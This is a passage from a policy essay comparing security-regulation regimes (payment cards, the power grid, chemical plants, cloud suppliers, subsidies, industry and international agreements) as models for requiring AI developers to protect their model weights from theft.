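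Any of these regimes could reward paperwork rather than security. The Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit found that some of them lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. Detailed rules are easier to check, but Mitch and colleagues heard from security experts that companies may just complete the checklist and assume they are safe. Broad goals, such as "stop state attackers from copying the weights", let companies use better ideas, but the inspector must be skilled enough to judge their plans. Having skilled hackers try to steal the weights avoids some of both problems, because a company can't pass that test with good documents alone.

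### Card payments: nearly universal rules, poor compliance

Businesses that accept payment cards are expected to follow PCI DSS, a data security standard that the major card companies maintain through a joint council. The standard applies to shops through a chain of contracts, not by law. The card company sets rules for the banks that process card payments, and each bank is responsible for the shops it serves. According to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, Visa can charge the bank if a shop doesn't comply.

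This arrangement solves the problem of covering all competitors. A shop can hardly do without card payments, so it cannot openly reject the standard to undercut a competitor. The rules also apply across borders without a treaty, because the card networks operate internationally.

Most organisations in recent Verizon surveys fell short of PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, even though it nominally bound them all. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites these surveys, in which the share of organisations in full compliance fell from 43.4% in 2020 to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. The last drop may be temporary, since companies were preparing for a new version of the standard. Full compliance is also a demanding measure, because a company that misses a single requirement fails it.

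Park and Hastings blame weak enforcement. Reported fines run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month, which is small for a large retailer, and the bank that polices a shop also earns money from it, so it may not want to drive the shop away. Their comparison with other regimes is less convincing. They calculated a 92% success rate for the American health privacy law from how rarely the regulator imposes penalties, a method that would give 100% to a regulator that never punished anyone.

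PCI DSS certificates were not always reliable either. Mitch and colleagues describe tests of the tools that scan shops' networks for compliance. Some tools missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious security holes still received certificates.

A similar private regime for AI would need someone who controls something every developer needs, as card companies control access to card payments. A consortium of developers has no such control. The regime would also need inspectors who don't depend on the companies they inspect, which is why Park and Hastings recommend an independent authority for card payments.

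### The power grid: rules that customers pay for

The American power industry tried voluntary rules before it accepted compulsory ones. In 1965, a blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then set up the body now known as NERC to write reliability standards, but some companies did not fully follow them. After a larger blackout in 2003, NERC itself pressed for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005.

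The power industry drafts NERC's security rules, called the CIP (Critical Infrastructure Protection) standards, and a federal regulator now approves them and makes them binding. The standards cover everyone mainly because power companies share a network, so one careless company can cause blackouts for its neighbours. AI developers are less closely connected. A theft from one doesn't switch off another's servers, though the thief may use the stolen model to take customers from both.

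Many utilities also have a way to pay for security that no AI developer has. A utility with a local monopoly can ask its regulator to include security costs in the rates it approves, and the regulator checks whether the spending was reasonable. A utility that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year could cover an extra $20 million in annual spending by adding 0.2 cents to the price of each one. Its customers pay because they cannot easily buy from another network. Generators that sell power in competitive markets have no such guarantee, so they are in a position closer to an AI developer's.

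If a regulator let OpenAI add a security surcharge to its tokens, customers could switch to a seller without one. The nearest workable equivalent would be a levy on every token sold, including tokens from open-weight models, to fund weight security. This would bind all sellers equally, but it would also make hosts of public models pay to protect their competitors' property. The levy would be hard to justify unless the public received the main benefit.

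Guaranteed cost recovery lets a company charge its customers for security, so the company has less reason to look for cheaper protection. Cost recovery also does not ensure that the rules are good. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 government review that found the grid's cybersecurity standards still did not fully cover recognised best practice.

### Chemical plants: a duty that expired

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS, were meant to keep dangerous chemicals away from terrorists. A site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report its holdings to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department judged the site high-risk, the owner had to write a security plan. About 3,200 sites were judged high-risk when the programme ended, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*.

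Each plan had to meet 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling who could enter, but owners could choose how. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that stores chemicals in one building, where controlling that building's doors makes more sense than fencing the campus.

This design answers part of the objection that security rules favour large firms. The duty depended on how dangerous a site's chemicals were, not on the owner's revenue, and owners could look for cheap ways to meet it. AI rules could likewise base duties on what a model can do, whatever the developer's size. The cost could still be a heavy burden for a small company. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 20% of revenue for a developer that earns $100 million and 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. Mitch and colleagues report that defence security rules already keep some small firms out of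 government work.

CFATS failed because Congress had given it an end date. Axios (2023) reported that the House voted 409–1 for a two-year renewal, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage, and the programme expired in July 2023. Inspectors could then no longer enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* describes cancelled inspections and about 100 inspectors who turned to a separate, voluntary programme. Murray, the official in charge of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that for the first time in 15 years the country had no regulatory programme of this kind.

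The regulated companies wanted the lapsed programme restored. *Congress Must Act*, a plea from their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, stresses that the programme let companies check employees against the FBI's terrorist database, which they cannot do themselves. More than three years after the lapse, companies still could not run these checks, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO also found that the number of staff working on chemical security had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year.

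An AI security law with an end date could stop binding developers well before it expires. Secure buildings take years to construct, so a developer that expects the law to lapse in two years has good reason to put off starting one, and so do its rivals. Permanent legal authority avoids this problem, but the detailed standards would still need frequent revision. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

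The chemical companies' reaction also suggests a way to win support for a law. If the government offered developers something they cannot buy, such as checks of new employees against intelligence files, they would have a reason to defend the programme that provides it.

### Putting the duty on cloud and chip companies

Cloud companies and chipmakers hold a position in AI similar to that of the card networks. Most developers rent servers from a few cloud companies, and most of those servers contain NVIDIA GPUs. A law could require cloud companies to run secret models only on protected machines, or require chipmakers to build stronger protection for weights into their chips.

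A regulator would then supervise only a few suppliers, who could spread the engineering cost over all their customers. Small developers would benefit most, since they could rent secure servers without hiring specialists to design them.

Such a rule could also reach open-weight hosts if it required cloud companies to run all AI models in confidential mode. The hosts would then lose throughput too. In the four-firm example, the rule would bind all four firms instead of three, and pass-through would rise from 60% to 80%. For a host that spends 20 cents on computing per million tokens, a 3% throughput loss adds about 0.6 cents. That money would protect customers' data but not any secret weights. This may be a tolerable price for equal treatment, but at a 25% loss the host would pay almost 7 cents more per million tokens for protection that its customers may not want.

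Rules for suppliers cannot replace rules for developers, because developers would still have to deal with insiders and with copies of the weights on other machines. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so the law would also have to cover companies that supply themselves. Foreign hosts could avoid the law by using other chips and clouds.

Cloud companies would also face the same conflict of interest as the banks that police shops, with far more money involved. A supplier that expects a share of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments would be slow to cut Anthropic off over a failed inspection. A public inspector could check the servers instead, and the cloud company would only have to fix what the inspector finds.

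Confidential computing may need more work before a law can require it everywhere. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet used it at the scale of the largest planned data centres, which would hold millions of GPUs.

### Subsidies and shared technology

A subsidy can raise security spending without binding anyone. The measure in the earlier example costs $100 million but is worth only $50 million to the developer, so a subsidy of slightly more than $50 million is enough to make the developer buy it. The developer doesn't have to raise its price, so it no longer matters whether a foreign rival or an open-weight host has the same duty.

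Only the developer knows what the measure is worth to it, and it has a reason to understate that value to get the subsidy. If the true value is $120 million, the developer would have paid for the measure without the subsidy. Taxpayers may also object to subsidizing a company as rich as Anthropic.

Shared technology is easier to justify, because the government pays for it once and every developer can use it. Mitch and colleagues propose public research on tamper-resistant hardware for weights, large trials of confidential computing, and devices that limit how fast data can leave a server. They also compared the 126 security measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 to SL4 with existing technical standards. Several measures had no detailed standard, including automated tests that try to steal the weights and monitoring of how people and programs use them. Without common standards, each developer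 has to work out such measures alone.

Model-serving software adapted to confidential computing is a good candidate for sharing. Large developers can afford to write their own, so publishing it would mainly help small ones and reduce the advantage that security rules give large firms.

Government agencies could also lend expertise. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already test defence contractors' networks for free and could do the same for AI developers. But the agencies would need enough staff, which other programmes have struggled to maintain. The office that enforces the health privacy law lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while its caseload grew, according to Mitch and colleagues.

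### Agreements among developers

Developers could also agree among themselves to protect their weights. In the earlier example, two rivals are both better off if they both protect their weights, but either one can then gain $1.4 billion a year by secretly cutting back on security. If auditors catch cheating half the time, the penalty has to exceed $2.8 billion to make it unprofitable. A consortium that can only withdraw a certificate is unlikely to impose a loss that large, unless major customers insist on the certificate.

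Antitrust law limits what the agreement can contain. American courts generally allow competitors to set a common technical standard if its benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but they treat an agreement on prices far more harshly. Developers could probably agree to encrypt their weights and admit outside auditors, but not to add the same five-cent security charge to every million tokens. A promise to delay new models until their defences are ready would be risky because it would withhold products from customers. A standard written by large developers would also be risky if it shut out small ones. A law avoids most of these problems because the government, rather than competitors, sets the requirements.

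Companies have clearer legal protection when they share information about attacks. A 2015 law shields them from antitrust and other liability for sharing signs of a cyber threat with one another or with the federal government. It does not cover agreements about how much to spend on security. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the law's long-term authority ran out in autumn 2025 and that Congress has since extended it only for short periods. Senator Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term renewal to restrict government pressure on social media companies.

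Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January. That may not settle the matter, since he was in the minority when he blocked the chemical programme in 2023. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had seen little change in how much they share, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting. He also wants the law to mention distillation attacks, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model.

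### International agreement

National rules don't bind foreign developers. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict American requirements could help competitors in countries such as China, who may not face similar ones. An international agreement could remove this advantage, but a government that hopes to steal American weights wouldn't want them to be better protected.

Governments could more plausibly agree on protection against criminals and terrorists, roughly SL3, because most of them want to keep powerful models away from these groups. Agreement on SL5 is less plausible because the attackers at that level are the intelligence services of the governments that would have to sign.

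Inspections would be awkward even at the lower level, because a foreign inspector who learns how a developer guards its weights also learns how to attack them. Attestation could let the inspector check a server's software without access to the weights, but it could not reveal a copy of the weights on an undeclared server.

An agreement on secret weights would also fail to equalise costs with developers that publish theirs. A Chinese company that releases its model for anyone to download could sign the agreement and have no weights to protect. Restricting such releases would remove this difference, but it would also take away cheap models that many businesses use, and it would have to be justified by the danger of the models themselves.

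Governments can bind some foreign developers without a treaty by making security a condition of selling in their market, as the EU already does. Every developer that sells there then faces the same rule, wherever it is based. The approach resembles the card companies' rules, and it works best when the market is too valuable for developers to give up. If the governments of several large markets accepted one another's inspections, a developer could satisfy them all with one set of defences and would not have to reveal its security plans to a different inspector in each market.
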